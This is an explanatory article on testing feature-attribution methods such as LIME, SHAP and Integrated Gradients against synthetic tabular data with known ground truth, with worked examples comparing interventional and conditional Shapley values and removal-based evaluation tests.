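# Testing post-hoc explanation methods on synthetic tabular data with known ground truth

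## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why is it hard to check?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's predictions that a separate procedure generates after training. For tabular data, it is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known procedures for producing them. These explanations are hard to check on real data because there is no known correct attribution to compare them with. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on tables they generate from their own formula, so that they know which features matter and can check whether the explanation identifies them.

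Each row of a table describes one case, such as a loan applicant. One column holds the outcome, and each of the others holds a feature, such as age or income. Training produces a function f that takes a row's feature values x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a prediction f(x), either a quantity or the probability of a class. A person can read a linear model with three features, but a random forest of a thousand decision trees is too large to read. Post-hoc methods are meant to explain models like the forest.

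Some explanations concern a single row, such as why an applicant got a particular score, and others summarise the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that a feature can matter across the table but be irrelevant to one prediction, or the reverse. For example, a past bankruptcy may decide the scores of the few applicants who have one but have little effect on average. Analysts often combine single-row explanations into a summary of the model by averaging the size of each feature's attribution over many rows.

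### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the premise that a model may be complicated overall and still be roughly linear near one row. LIME looks for a simple model g that mimics f close to the row x, by minimising

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where L is the error of g on artificial rows, π_x weights those rows by their closeness to x, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the public software does with a table of continuous features:

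1. It cuts each feature's range into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. It then makes 5,000 artificial rows. For every feature in every row it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution.
2. It runs f on the artificial rows and weights each one by exp(−k/2ν²), where k counts the features whose bin differs from the original row's and ν is a width setting.
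3. It recodes each artificial row as ones and zeros, with a one wherever the feature falls in the same bin as in the original row, and fits a weighted linear regression of the predictions on these codes.
4. The user reads the coefficients. A coefficient of 0.2 on "age between 25 and 33" means that the fitted prediction is 0.2 higher inside that age bracket than outside it.

The term "local" applies only loosely here. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), and at that width an artificial row that shares no bin with the original still has a weight of exp(−2/3), about half the maximum. The sampling also treats each feature separately, so the artificial rows don't reproduce even strong correlations in the training data.

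Garreau and von Luxburg proved that features f ignores get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, and that for a linear f each coefficient is proportional to the true weight. These results are reassuring, but the factor of proportionality is the feature's average value in the row's own bin minus the mean of its averages in the other bins, which can be zero. In one experiment on evenly spread data, they explained a linear model's prediction for a row in the middle of the range, and using five bins instead of four pushed every coefficient to nearly zero, though the model was the same. In another, changing ν flipped the sign of a coefficient for an unchanged model trained on wine data.

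Some versions of LIME skip the bins and regress on the raw values. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) stress in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that the coefficient is then a slope. To get a contribution, the user must multiply it by the feature's distance from some reference value.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on an idea from cooperative game theory. Reveal a row's feature values one at a time and record how much the expected prediction moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average step over all the orders in which the features can appear:

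$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

F is the set of all features, S is a subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive attribution method with that property that also gives absent features zero and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

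The exact sum runs over every subset of features, 32,768 of them for a table with 15 columns, so SHAP software usually estimates it. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression much like LIME's returns the Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, and their Kernel SHAP runs that regression on a sample of subsets. Computing v(S) is harder. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the expected prediction given the known features, then simplified the calculation by assuming the features are independent. Interventional Shapley values fill in absent features without regard to the present ones, while conditional Shapley values fill them in from their distribution given the present ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two generally agree only when the features are independent.

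A linear model with independent features is small enough to work by hand. Let a credit-risk score be

score = 10 + 2 × missed payments + 3 × open loans − 1 × years in job,

and let the averages in the table be 4 missed payments, 1 open loan and 5 years in the job. The average score is 10 + 8 + 3 − 5 = 16. An applicant with 6 missed payments, no open loans and 5 years in the job scores 10 + 12 + 0 − 5 = 17.

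The Shapley value for missed payments is a weighted average of how much the expected score changes on learning that the applicant has 6. If nothing else is known, the expected score rises from 16 to 20. If only the open loans are known, it rises from 13 to 17. If only the years in the job are known, it rises from 16 to 20, and if both are known, from 13 to 17. These four cases have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the change is +4 in each, so the Shapley value is 4. The same calculation gives −3 for open loans and 0 for years in the job. The three values add up to 1, which is the difference between the applicant's score of 17 and the expected score of 16 when nothing is known. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for this case multiplies each feature's weight in the model by the feature's distance from its average.

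The order makes no difference in a linear model, but it does when features interact, meaning that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. For example, if f = x₁x₂, the features are independent and both average zero, and the row is (1, 1), then whichever feature comes second is credited with the whole rise from 0 to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half.

### Gradients and partial dependence

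Input-times-gradient, another method that recurs in tests on tabular data, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of f at the row, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe it as the natural extension of inspecting coefficient times value in a linear model. The method fails where f is flat. If f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the slope at x = 2 is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero even though it raised the output to 1.

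Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the row and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, this gives 1, and in general the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Partial dependence summarises the whole model as a curve. For each value a feature might take, the curve shows the average prediction after setting that feature to that value in every row and leaving the other features unchanged.

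Applied to the credit applicant above, these definitions give different numbers.

| Feature | Slope | Shapley value | Input-times-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Open loans | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Years in job | −1 | 0 | −5 |

Open loans rank first by size in one column, second in the next and last in the third, though none of the columns contains a mistake. Integrated Gradients reproduces the Shapley column if the baseline is the average applicant and the last column if the baseline is zero.

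### Why a real table holds no correct attribution

An analyst can check predictions against the outcome column, but no column records how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it.

The problem remains even with full access to the model. The credit score is completely transparent, but it still yields three sets of numbers because "contribution" has no meaning until someone decides what to compare the row with. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on choices such as the reference point or what it means for a feature to be absent.

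An explanation can also be checked against more than one truth. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the features that influence the model's prediction (model-level truth) from the features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data (data-level truth). With a real table, the analyst can query the model but has no access to the process that generated the data. Users still confuse the two truths. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data.

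When an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to identify the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated errors caused by the attribution method from errors caused by the model or by altering the data, so they designed their method from axioms instead.

### The usual substitutes

Practitioners routinely compare methods with one another, which takes little effort. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen them disagree. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models trained on two real tables, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and the German Credit records of loan applicants. For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs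 of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings on some rows. In a follow-up survey on how practitioners resolve such conflicts, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

Even if explanation methods agreed, that would prove little about whether they were right, since methods that share a flaw will agree on the wrong answer. Krishna and colleagues found that input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently gave similar answers. This is likely from their formulas alone, because input-times-gradient is a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is flawed either. In the credit example, the methods disagree although none of them is flawed.

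Another check removes features and measures how much the prediction changes. Removing a feature that the explanation ranks highly should change the prediction a lot. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies one such check, the Faithfulness Estimate, to tabular classifiers. Its score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the attributions align perfectly with the changes in the prediction. But a model needs a value in every column, so removing a feature means replacing its value, and the model can end up scoring an impossible row. For example, replacing a pensioner's age with the table's average of 41 while keeping their other values could produce a 41-year-old with 45 years of employment.

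Hooker and colleagues measured how much this can distort a test, using an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy. After they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks of the same design, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from showing the model inputs unlike its training images, rather than from lost information. Tests on tabular data can confuse the same two causes, though the proportions may differ because tables have fewer redundant inputs than images.

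Removal tests are also partly circular. Both the tester and an explanation method that fills in absent features have to choose replacement values, so a method can score well simply because it made the same choice as the tester. Selbæk and Hammer tested several quality measures by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether the scores got worse. Infidelity is an established measure that compares the changes an explanation implies with the changes in the model's output. Its score did not get worse when they shuffled an explanation's attributions.

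Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, to deal with the unfamiliar inputs. The tester computes attributions for every training and test example, replaces the top-ranked share of features in each with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy gives the explanation a better score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged two limitations. The first is that the retrained model is not the one being explained. The second is that if two columns carry the same information, as monthly and annual salary do, deleting one does not lower the new model's accuracy, however heavily the original model relied on it.

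Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a deeper fault, which can be shown with two features. Each feature is a fair coin flip, and the outcome always equals feature 1. Suppose an explanation truthfully reports which feature the model relies on, and half the time that is feature 2. In those cases ROAR deletes feature 2, the new model can still copy feature 1, and the truthful explanation scores badly. A rule that always marks feature 1, whatever the model does, scores better because deletion then always removes the only useful column and accuracy drops to chance. Yet the rule contains no information about the model. An explanation scores well under ROAR if it locates information about the outcome in the data, whether or not the model uses that information. The problem also appeared on image benchmarks, where blurring an attribution map improved the ROAR result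 in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring adds no information about the model.

The growing number of measures for checking explanations has not brought agreement. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted over 400, and they say many are unreliable because there is no external reference to compare against. The same problem arises when judging clusters in unlabelled data.

### The case for synthetic data

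One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a model that people can already read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with text classifiers, training decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any one prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The test didn't check whether LIME gave the features the right weights, and it covered only models that hardly need a post-hoc explanation.

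Hooker and colleagues used synthetic data to show that ROAR worked. They generated 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the outcome, and scored the exact reverse of the true ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the plain removal test rated the worst possible ranking as a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. However, all 16 features share a noise term, so a linear model can put weight on the 12 uninformative features to cancel noise in the other 4. Whether those 12 should get zero importance depends on whether the tester defines ground truth by which features carry information about the outcome or by which features the model uses.

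With synthetic data, the tester knows how the outcome was produced. For example, the outcome might be 3x₁ + 2x₂ plus random noise, with eight more columns that have no effect on it. A tester who also writes the model by hand knows exactly what it computes. If the features are independent and can take any combination of values, replacing one feature's value produces another row that could really have occurred.

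People can also choose a method based on measured results instead of habit. In the controlled tests in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), no attribution method performed best in every setting, and a method chosen for its reputation may give plausible but inaccurate explanations.

The tester can also change one property of the data at a time, such as the correlation between two features, the number of irrelevant columns, or the strength of an interaction. Real tables do not allow this. Krishna and colleagues saw more disagreement between methods on German Credit than on COMPAS and suggested that the number of features, 20 against 7, might be the reason. But German Credit also has fewer rows, 1,000 against 4,937, and it concerns borrowers instead of defendants. With a generator, a tester can produce two tables that differ only in the number of features and check whether the disagreement changes.

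## What counts as the correct explanation?

With synthetic data the tester knows the formula behind the outcome, but the formula alone does not determine how to divide a prediction among the features. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The outcome is y = 2x₁, without noise, and a trained model has learned this formula exactly, so f(x) = 2x₁. For the row (1, 1) the model predicts 2, against an average prediction of 0. Interventional Shapley values give x₁ the whole 2 and x₂ nothing, while conditional Shapley values give x₁ 1.5 and x₂ 0.5, and both calculations are correct.

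### Model-level and data-level truth

Here the model and the formula are identical, so what is true of one is true of the other. They can conflict when the model learns something else. Suppose the training table lacks x₁. Given x₂, the average value of x₁ is half of x₂, and y is twice x₁, so the best prediction of y is x₂ and the model becomes f(x) = x₂. The model-level truth is then that only x₂ matters, while the data-level truth is that only x₁ does. An explanation that gives x₂ all the credit describes the model correctly but fails a test that uses the formula as the correct answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues favour the model-level truth, even for a model that relies on spurious correlations, and they criticise several earlier tabular tests for defining the answer without reference to the model.

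Data-level truth itself has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define each kind of relevance by what would make a feature irrelevant, and they do not single out one kind as universally correct. Their definitions give different results for x₂ in the original example. It is relevant by simple association because it correlates with the outcome. It is irrelevant by conditional association because it adds no information once the analyst knows x₁, and irrelevant to predictive accuracy because the best model without it does as well as the best model with it.

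Whether x₂ has a causal effect on y depends on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated, which the formula y = 2x₁ does not specify. If x₂ causes x₁, raising x₂ by 1 raises x₁ by 0.5 on average, and so raises y by 1. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third variable drives both, raising x₂ does not change y. All three arrangements can produce the same table. Many testers draw correlated features from a covariance matrix, which does not determine which arrangement holds.

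Some of the definitions agree under certain conditions. Raskutti and colleagues proved that "the function depends on this feature" and "this feature is associated with the outcome given the others" pick out the same features when the outcome has no noise, no feature is redundant, and some regularity conditions hold. The two definitions can disagree when a feature is redundant. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, both would be irrelevant under the second definition, including the one in the formula, because neither adds information about the outcome once the other is known.

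### Five definitions on one row

The **slope** is how much the prediction changes per unit increase in a feature while the other features stay fixed. Here it is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ on every row.

The **coefficient times the deviation from the mean**, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), measures how far the row's value of xᵢ moves a linear model's prediction from its average. For the row (1, 1), it is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 for x₁ and 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 for x₂.

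Both kinds of **Shapley value** use the same averaging. With two features there are only two orders, each with weight one half:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

Three of the four values of v are the same under both definitions. When neither feature is known, the expected prediction is v(∅) = 0. When x₁ = 1 is known, the prediction is 2 for any x₂, so v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 2. The definitions differ only in v({2}), the expected prediction when x₂ = 1 is known and x₁ is not.

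The interventional version is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the absent features X_rest come from their own distribution, regardless of the known ones. The average of x₁ is 0, so v({2}) = 2 × 0 = 0. Then

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.

The conditional version is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the absent features come from their distribution given the known ones. For these two features the average of x₁ given x₂ is 0.5x₂, which is 0.5 on this row, so v({2}) = 2 × 0.5 = 1. Then

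φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 1.5 and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.5.

So the 0.5 for x₂ comes from the order where x₂ is first. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1, although the model never uses x₂.

**Statistical association** with the outcome involves no model and no row. The correlation with y is 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
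|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | 0 | How fast does the prediction change as this feature changes and the other stays fixed? |
| Coefficient × deviation | 2 | 0 | How far does this row's value move the prediction from the average? |
| Interventional Shapley value | 2 | 0 | How much does the prediction change, on average, if someone sets this input to the row's value? |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | How much does the expected prediction change on learning this value? |
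| Correlation with the outcome | 1 | 0.5 | How closely does this feature move with the outcome across the table? |

The first two lines of the table agree only because x₁ is one unit above its mean. On the row (0, 1), the slope of x₁ is still 2, but its deviation and interventional value are both 0. These two values always match for a linear model. The conditional values on that row are −0.5 and 0.5, even though the prediction equals the average. Learning x₂ = 1 raises the expectation, and learning x₁ = 0 brings it back down.

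For any correlation ρ, the conditional values in this example are 2x₁ − ρx₂ for x₁ and ρx₂ for x₂. At ρ = 0 they match the interventional values. As ρ approaches 1, both values on the row (1, 1) approach 1. On the row (1, −1) with ρ = 0.5, x₁, the only feature in the model, gets 2.5, which is more than the entire prediction of 2, and x₂ gets −0.5.

Conversely, a model can use a feature that has no association with the outcome. For example, a suppressor variable is independent of the outcome, but a good model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

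### One prediction or the whole table

The interventional contribution of x₁ is zero on the row (0, 1), although x₁ is the only feature the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues find that earlier tabular tests commonly use the weights in the generating formula as the correct explanation. These weights give each feature one importance for the entire table, so they cannot show whether an attribution for a particular row is right.

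Global importance can also be defined in more than one way. Averaging the absolute interventional values over all rows gives about 1.6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. An older approach applies the Shapley formula to R², the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace it to work by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001. In the example, R² is 1 with x₁ alone, 0.25 with x₂ alone and 1 with both, so x₁ gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.875 and x₂ gets 0.125. These figures are shares of the outcome's variance across the table, not contributions to any single prediction.

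### True to the model or true to the data?

In 2019 researchers disagreed about which Shapley value was correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for the interventional value by distinguishing features in the world from inputs to a program. Income and spending may be correlated among customers, but a program accepts any pair of numbers, and setting one input leaves the other unchanged. To find out what an input does, the analyst should therefore draw the remaining inputs without conditioning on it. For Janzing and colleagues, the independence assumption that Lundberg and Lee had made as a shortcut gave the correct definition.

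Their main example is an extreme version of the one above. Two binary features are always equal, each value is equally likely, and f(x) = x₁. On the row (1, 1), the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is ¼, so a feature that the model ignores receives credit. This happens because Shapley values guarantee zero credit only to a feature that never changes v, and in the conditional version x₂ does change v, since knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, add that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

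The objection to interventional values is that they require predictions for rows that could not exist. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes the usual procedure as splicing data points together. This causes no problem for f(x) = 2x₁, because the function behaves the same way everywhere. But with the same two equal binary features, the model f(x) = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) predicts exactly x₁ on every row that can occur and 11 at the impossible input (1, 0). On the row (1, 1), where the prediction is 1, the interventional values are 3 and −2.5, and they are this large only because of that impossible input. The conditional values are ¼ each. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional values in risk management for this kind of reason, arguing that interventional values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

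The interventional values of 3 and −2.5 still accurately describe the function, whose output changes sharply with x₂. This sensitivity matters only if someone will give the model such a row. Someone trying to debug or attack the model would want to know about it, but a loan officer explaining one ordinary decision might not.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the application, and tried to show this with one case for each. They also used real data to show how an unused feature can receive credit. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, and including it in the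 explanation lowered the importance of the other features. They suggested that crediting unused features could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive attribute through features correlated with it, but noted that a simple correlation analysis can also find those features.

To argue for being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test almost guarantees this result, because in a linear model the interventional value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment shows that the interventional definition works well for choosing which features to reset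 in order to lower the model's prediction. But it is weak evidence that the definition would help real applicants, who usually can't change one circumstance without changing others correlated with it.

To illustrate the case for conditional Shapley values, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes' expression in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by average absolute Shapley value recovered more of the 40 with conditional values than with interventional ones. If the Lasso gives one of the 40 genes zero weight, that gene's interventional value is zero, but its conditional value can still be nonzero if the gene is correlated with one the Lasso kept.

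The name "true to the data" overstates what conditional values do. They spread credit to correlated genes whether or not those genes belong to the 40, just as x₂ gets 0.5 in the two-feature example without appearing in the formula. They also depend on the model being explained. For the model f(x) = x₂, trained without x₁, the conditional values on the row (1, 1) are 0.25 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂, so most of the credit still goes to x₂, which has no part in producing the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. With interventional values, an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, recovered a similar number of true genes. It took seconds to fit, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

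Later work has tried to combine the two positions. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) includes the data density, p, in the calculation and guarantees zero attribution only to a feature that affects neither f nor p. The attributions then add up to a difference in f(x)p(x), the prediction multiplied by the density, which is harder to interpret than a difference in predictions. *RelShap* (2026) treats the two directions of a dependence differently. In its example, x₁ runs from 1 to 8 and x₂ is half of x₁, rounded up, so x₁ determines x₂, but each value of x₂ leaves two possible values of x₁. When x₁ is known, the method computes x₂ from it; otherwise, it draws missing values independently. As a result, x₁ gets half the credit in a model that uses only x₂, while x₂ gets none in a model that uses only x₁.

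Researchers have not settled on either definition. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, default to interventional values, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that analysts rated a variant that draws every absent feature separately as the clearest, although it creates even more impossible rows. These ratings measure readability and don't bear on correctness.

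Software that computes interventional values perfectly will return (2, 0) on the two-feature example, but a test that uses conditional values as its ground truth will record an error of 0.5 on each feature. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, let the tester choose either version and follow Chen and colleagues on when each is suitable. The interventional value has an advantage in tests of how well an explanation describes a model. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), on models that predict the time until an event, shows that when features are dependent, a conditional breakdown can make a feature with no influence look influential. An interventional breakdown of the log-hazard, the model's underlying risk score, differs from the true effects only where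 the model has learned the wrong ones.

### Interactions leave the split to convention

Making the features independent removes the conflict between the two Shapley values, but it does not guarantee a unique answer. It comes close to doing so for an additive model, which is a sum of functions of single features. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature. If the model multiplies features together, a feature's SHAP value can also depend on the values of the other features.

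For f(x) = x₁x₂ again, the prediction rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the row (1, 1). If the features change one at a time, the second to change gets credit for the whole rise. Any weighted average of the two orders gives x₁ a share w and x₂ the remaining 1 − w. All of these splits add up to the prediction, give zero to unused features and combine correctly when models are added together. Removing one feature at a time from the row (1, 1) makes each feature appear to contribute 1, because setting either to zero reduces the prediction to 0.

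Shapley values give each feature one half because of an additional axiom, symmetry, which requires equal credit for features that play identical roles. A user may have reason to reject this axiom. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead use causal knowledge to weight the orders in which features are added. If x₁ is known to come before x₂, one order can receive all the weight.

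Requiring symmetry also leaves more than one candidate. For f(x) = x₁²x₂ with the same row and baseline, the prediction again needs both features, and Shapley values give each one half. Integrated Gradients, which also satisfies a symmetry axiom, gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third. Sundararajan and Najmi proved a uniqueness result for each method, using different sets of axioms. Proving that a method is the only one satisfying certain axioms therefore doesn't make its answer the ground truth for someone who hasn't accepted those axioms.

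A feature's association with the outcome can miss an interaction completely. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips and the outcome is their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true. Each feature alone is statistically independent of the outcome, but the two together determine it.

### Relevance in Boolean functions

Categorical tables often contain rules such as "approve if the applicant has a job and no arrears". *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020) builds tests from such rules. It defines the correct explanation by adapting a feature's influence on a Boolean function, which is the share of all possible inputs on which flipping that feature changes the output. For x₁ AND x₂, each feature has an influence of one half. Influence describes the function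 as a whole, but the tests apply the same idea to each row.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, restate the rule that a feature is relevant if it is decisive for the value of its parent node, the operator that takes it as an input. In "true AND false", only the false input is relevant, because flipping it makes the result true, while flipping the true input changes nothing. In an XOR, both inputs are always relevant.

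Each dataset in *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, from the University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair, has 12 Boolean features and contains all 4,096 combinations exactly once. A formula using the first few features determines the outcome, the other features are noise, and an extra column lists the relevant features for each row. Tritscher and colleagues trained neural networks to 100% accuracy on these datasets. Because the datasets cover every possible input, each network still matches the formula when any feature is flipped, so the model-level and data-level truths are the same. Even so, the explanation methods they tested often failed on basic relationships.

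The definition is harder to defend when both inputs of an AND are false. No single flip changes the output, so neither input is decisive, but it would be odd to report that nothing was responsible. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues raise this objection with the mirror case, "true OR true", and argue that both inputs matter. They replace the yes-or-no rule with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that must change to make this one decisive. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses a third convention, under which one false input is enough to explain a false AND. These conventions can be compared with interventional Shapley values by coding true as 1 and making each input true half the time, independently of the other.

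| Inputs to x₁ AND x₂ | Decisive when flipped | Enough to explain the output | Degree of responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | both | both together | 1, 1 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| true, false | x₂ | x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/8, −3/8 |
| false, false | neither | either one | ½, ½ | −1/8, −1/8 |

When both inputs are false, the third convention allows two equally good answers, so a test that lists only one would penalise a method for choosing the other. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) says in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that synthetic data should ideally permit a single valid rationale, and it cites Tritscher and colleagues' work among the cases where this does not always hold.

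The middle row of the table shows a disagreement that has led to broader criticism of Shapley values. The true input is not needed to explain the false output, but its Shapley value is 1/8, because learning that it is true raises the chance of a true output from ¼ to ½. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. The paper proves that for every even number of features from four upwards, there are Boolean functions and rows where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero. Shapley values are therefore not a reliable guide to which features are enough to guarantee a prediction, but they can still measure how much the expected output changes as features become known.

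## How is a synthetic test with a known answer built and scored?

A tester first draws the feature values and computes the outcome from a formula. The tester then trains a model on this table, or writes one by hand, and works out the true attributions. Finally, the tester runs the explanation methods on some of the rows and scores their attributions against the true ones. Choices at every step affect what a high score means.

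### Drawing the features

The simplest generators draw every feature independently. *Learning to Explain* (2018), which introduced the L2X explanation method, mostly uses ten features drawn from a standard normal distribution. Interventional and conditional Shapley values are equal on such data, so the tester doesn't have to choose between them.

Columns in real tables are usually correlated. To imitate this, testers often draw rows from a multivariate normal distribution, which has a mean for each feature and a covariance matrix that describes how the features vary together. If every pair of features has the same correlation, ρ, one number controls the dependence. For a table with distinct groups, such as students and pensioners, a tester can use a mixture, where the generator picks a group at random for each row and then draws the row from that group's own normal distribution.

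Many features, such as income, are far from normally distributed. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, generate such features with a copula, which separates the distribution of each feature from the dependence between features. With a Gaussian copula, the generator draws correlated normal values, converts each to its percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the distribution the tester chose for that feature. For example, a draw of 1 is at the 84th percentile of the standard normal distribution, so it becomes 0.68 for a feature spread evenly between −1 and 1.

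Their generator can also add columns that the outcome formula doesn't use. Nuisance features are independent random numbers, and Barr and colleagues suggest using the attributions of these features as a baseline and scrutinizing any feature that scores lower. Redundant features are random linear combinations of the features in the formula. The correct attribution for a redundant feature is zero under data-level truth, but not necessarily under model-level truth, because a model can rely on it instead of the original features.

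### Computing the outcome

The outcome formula determines which features are relevant and whether they act separately or together. The linear, additive and piecewise rules below come from XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues' software library, and the interaction and switch rules come from *Learning to Explain*.

| Rule | Example | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ | x₁ to x₄ |
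| Nonlinear additive | sin(x₁) + abs(x₂) + x₃² + exp(x₄) | x₁ to x₄ |
| Piecewise constant | 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, plus similar steps in x₂ and x₃ | x₁ to x₃ |
| Interaction | x₁x₂ | x₁ and x₂, but only together |
| Boolean | x₁ AND x₂ | depends on the convention |
| Switch | x₁ selects a formula in x₂ to x₅ or one in x₆ to x₉ | x₁ and the four in the selected formula |

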